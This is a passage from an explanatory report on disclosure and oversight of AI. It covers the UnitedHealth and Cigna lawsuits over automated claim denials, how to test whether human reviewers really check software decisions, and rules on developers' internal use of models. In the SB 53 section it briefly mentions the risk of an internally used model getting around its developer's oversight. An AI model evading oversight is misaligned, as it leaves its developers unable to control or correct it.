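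UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators took part in decisions to end coverage. The dispute is about whether these people made the decisions or passed on the program's. That question is still open, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's rate of denials for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is strong evidence that something changed, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the figure doesn't isolate the program's effect.

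The best-known number in the case is weaker evidence. The patients allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. If the denials nobody appealed were wrong as often, about 9,000 of those 10,000 patients were wrongly refused care. If only the patients with the strongest cases appealed, the number could be much lower. Reversals are also common throughout Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of the time, and many of those denials presumably had nothing to do with nH Predict. So the 90% can't be read as the program's error rate, though it is a good reason to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

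The case is proceeding under contract law rather than an AI law. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, since its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that had promised less might have avoided the suit.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 on how it developed and used the program, what its AI review board said about it, and how it rewarded the employees who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. In August, the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against claims for overpaid premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The patients have until 31 December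 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler. Short for "procedure to diagnosis", it flags claims for a test or treatment that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, and a Cigna doctor then signs the denials. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, cited company documents in reporting that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (recounted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). That is about 100 hours of doctors'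 time in total, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at five minutes a claim.

Cigna calls the report misleading. It says the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim. It also says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*) and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

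If PxDx is only a list of permitted pairs of treatments and diagnoses, an AI disclosure law might never apply to it, even though its effect on a patient's bill would be the same. Colorado's new law might suit systems like this better because it regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that a doctor's control over its PxDx algorithm satisfies a health plan's requirement that a medical director decide what is medically necessary. He found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plan's plain language. The ruling is one of the clearest so far that a person's approval does not make an automated decision a human one. But it rests on the plan's wording, so it wouldn't necessarily help a patient whose plan doesn't specify who decides.

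The judge also found that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the system had not handled their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) lists six plaintiffs, so apparently half of them had never had a claim go through PxDx. Patients can't tell whether a doctor, a program or both produced a denial, so a line in the letter saying how Cigna had reviewed the claim would have been useful to both sides.

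Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, so two remain, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

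### Why regulators didn't find these systems first

Insurers have always processed claims in the back office, so no disclosure rule pushed nH Predict or PxDx there. The two cases still show what can happen with AI and similar software where customers don't see it, even in an industry with many regulators. Journalists used internal documents to bring both systems to public attention. No American authority had to approve either system before an insurer used it on patients, whereas European authorities assess a genetically modified soybean before anyone can feed it to pigs.

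Cigna's own documents recorded an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, and UnitedHealth had a board to review its AI. An inspector with the power to request the average time per denial could have found the problem in an afternoon without knowing how the software worked, but inspectors had no reason to ask.

The rules have become stricter. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, so a prediction from other patients' records is not enough. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for the health plans it covers by requiring a licensed professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary and allowing the state to inspect the software. How long that professional spends on each decision will again depend on whether anyone checks.

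### Low-risk uses and human checks that work

Much back-office AI can do little harm. The retailer might use a model to predict demand for garden chairs or to remove duplicate addresses from its mailing list. Requiring logs, trained overseers and notices for these uses would cost money and protect hardly anyone, so the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks makes sense. Cigna makes a similar argument about PxDx, which it says deals with common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. That is a fair point about any single claim, but if 300,000 denied bills averaged $100 each, they would total $30 million.

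AI can also be safer when employees use it to draft replies than when it answers customers directly. Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives a wrong answer in 400 of 10,000 chats. If employees send the model's drafts instead and catch half of the mistakes, customers no longer see an AI notice, but 200 fewer of them get a wrong answer. Clinicians in the hospital pilots described earlier did something similar when they discarded most of the drafts AI wrote for them.

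A check works only if the reviewer has enough time, the relevant information and permission to disagree. If the reports are right, the two insurers failed in different ways. Cigna's doctors had authority to approve claims but spent about a second on each and did not open the patient's file. UnitedHealth's coordinators knew their patients but were penalized under a target if they departed from the program's estimate. Both insurers would have satisfied a law that required only that a person be involved.

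California's three conditions are better, and an inspector can look for evidence that a company meets them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight under the AI Act. It suggests asking instead for the reviewer's name, the decisions they have the authority to make, the circumstances that make them step in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

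The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is weak evidence of how carefully they check its decisions. If they overrule it in one case out of 1,000, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the cases. An inspector could find out by having the company slip 100 plainly wrong denials into the reviewers' normal work. If they reversed 90, the review would be working, but if they reversed only three, the software would in effect be making the decisions.

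### AI that developers use before releasing it

AI companies use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to the public. A duty that starts at release doesn't apply during this time, and it never applies to a model the company doesn't release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has one duty of this kind. Developers of the most capable models must publish a report when they deploy a new one, which the law defines as making it available to someone outside the company. Internal use doesn't trigger this report, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those that arise when a model they use internally gets around their oversight. The quarterly summaries mentioned earlier go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and cover how the developer assesses the risk from internal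 use.

These duties cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a developer used an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants, SB 53 would not cover that use, though California's employment rules would. The state also depends on what the developer chooses to put in the summary, the weakness Kwon and Casper identified. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. This protection may prove more useful than the summaries, since the insurers' systems were exposed only through internal documents.

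The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and research, testing and development before that are exempt. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat internal use as equivalent to putting a model on the market if it is essential to a product that others use or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for a commercial product might meet that test, but could argue that the work is only research. Kwon and Casper think the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Even if they are right, few duties would apply to an internal coding assistant, because it is not on the high-risk list.

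Where the Act does apply, the EU has stronger powers than California. Under the July amendment, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. It can enter the developer's premises, examine its records, order it to keep documents and require it to explain how a system works. But the office probably can't supervise a model that a company uses only for research in San Francisco.

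Developers may keep a model internal to test it, to get ahead of competitors or to save the computing power that millions of users would need. They don't do it because consumers would pay less for a labelled model, so abolishing every AI label would not bring these models into view. Changing when disclosure duties start could, for instance to when a company first uses a model for real work or when its training passes a certain size. The AI Act already has a trigger based on training size. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, which can be months before release. The duty applies only to companies that put their models on the EU market, so a company that plans to keep a model for itself probably doesn't have to notify anyone.
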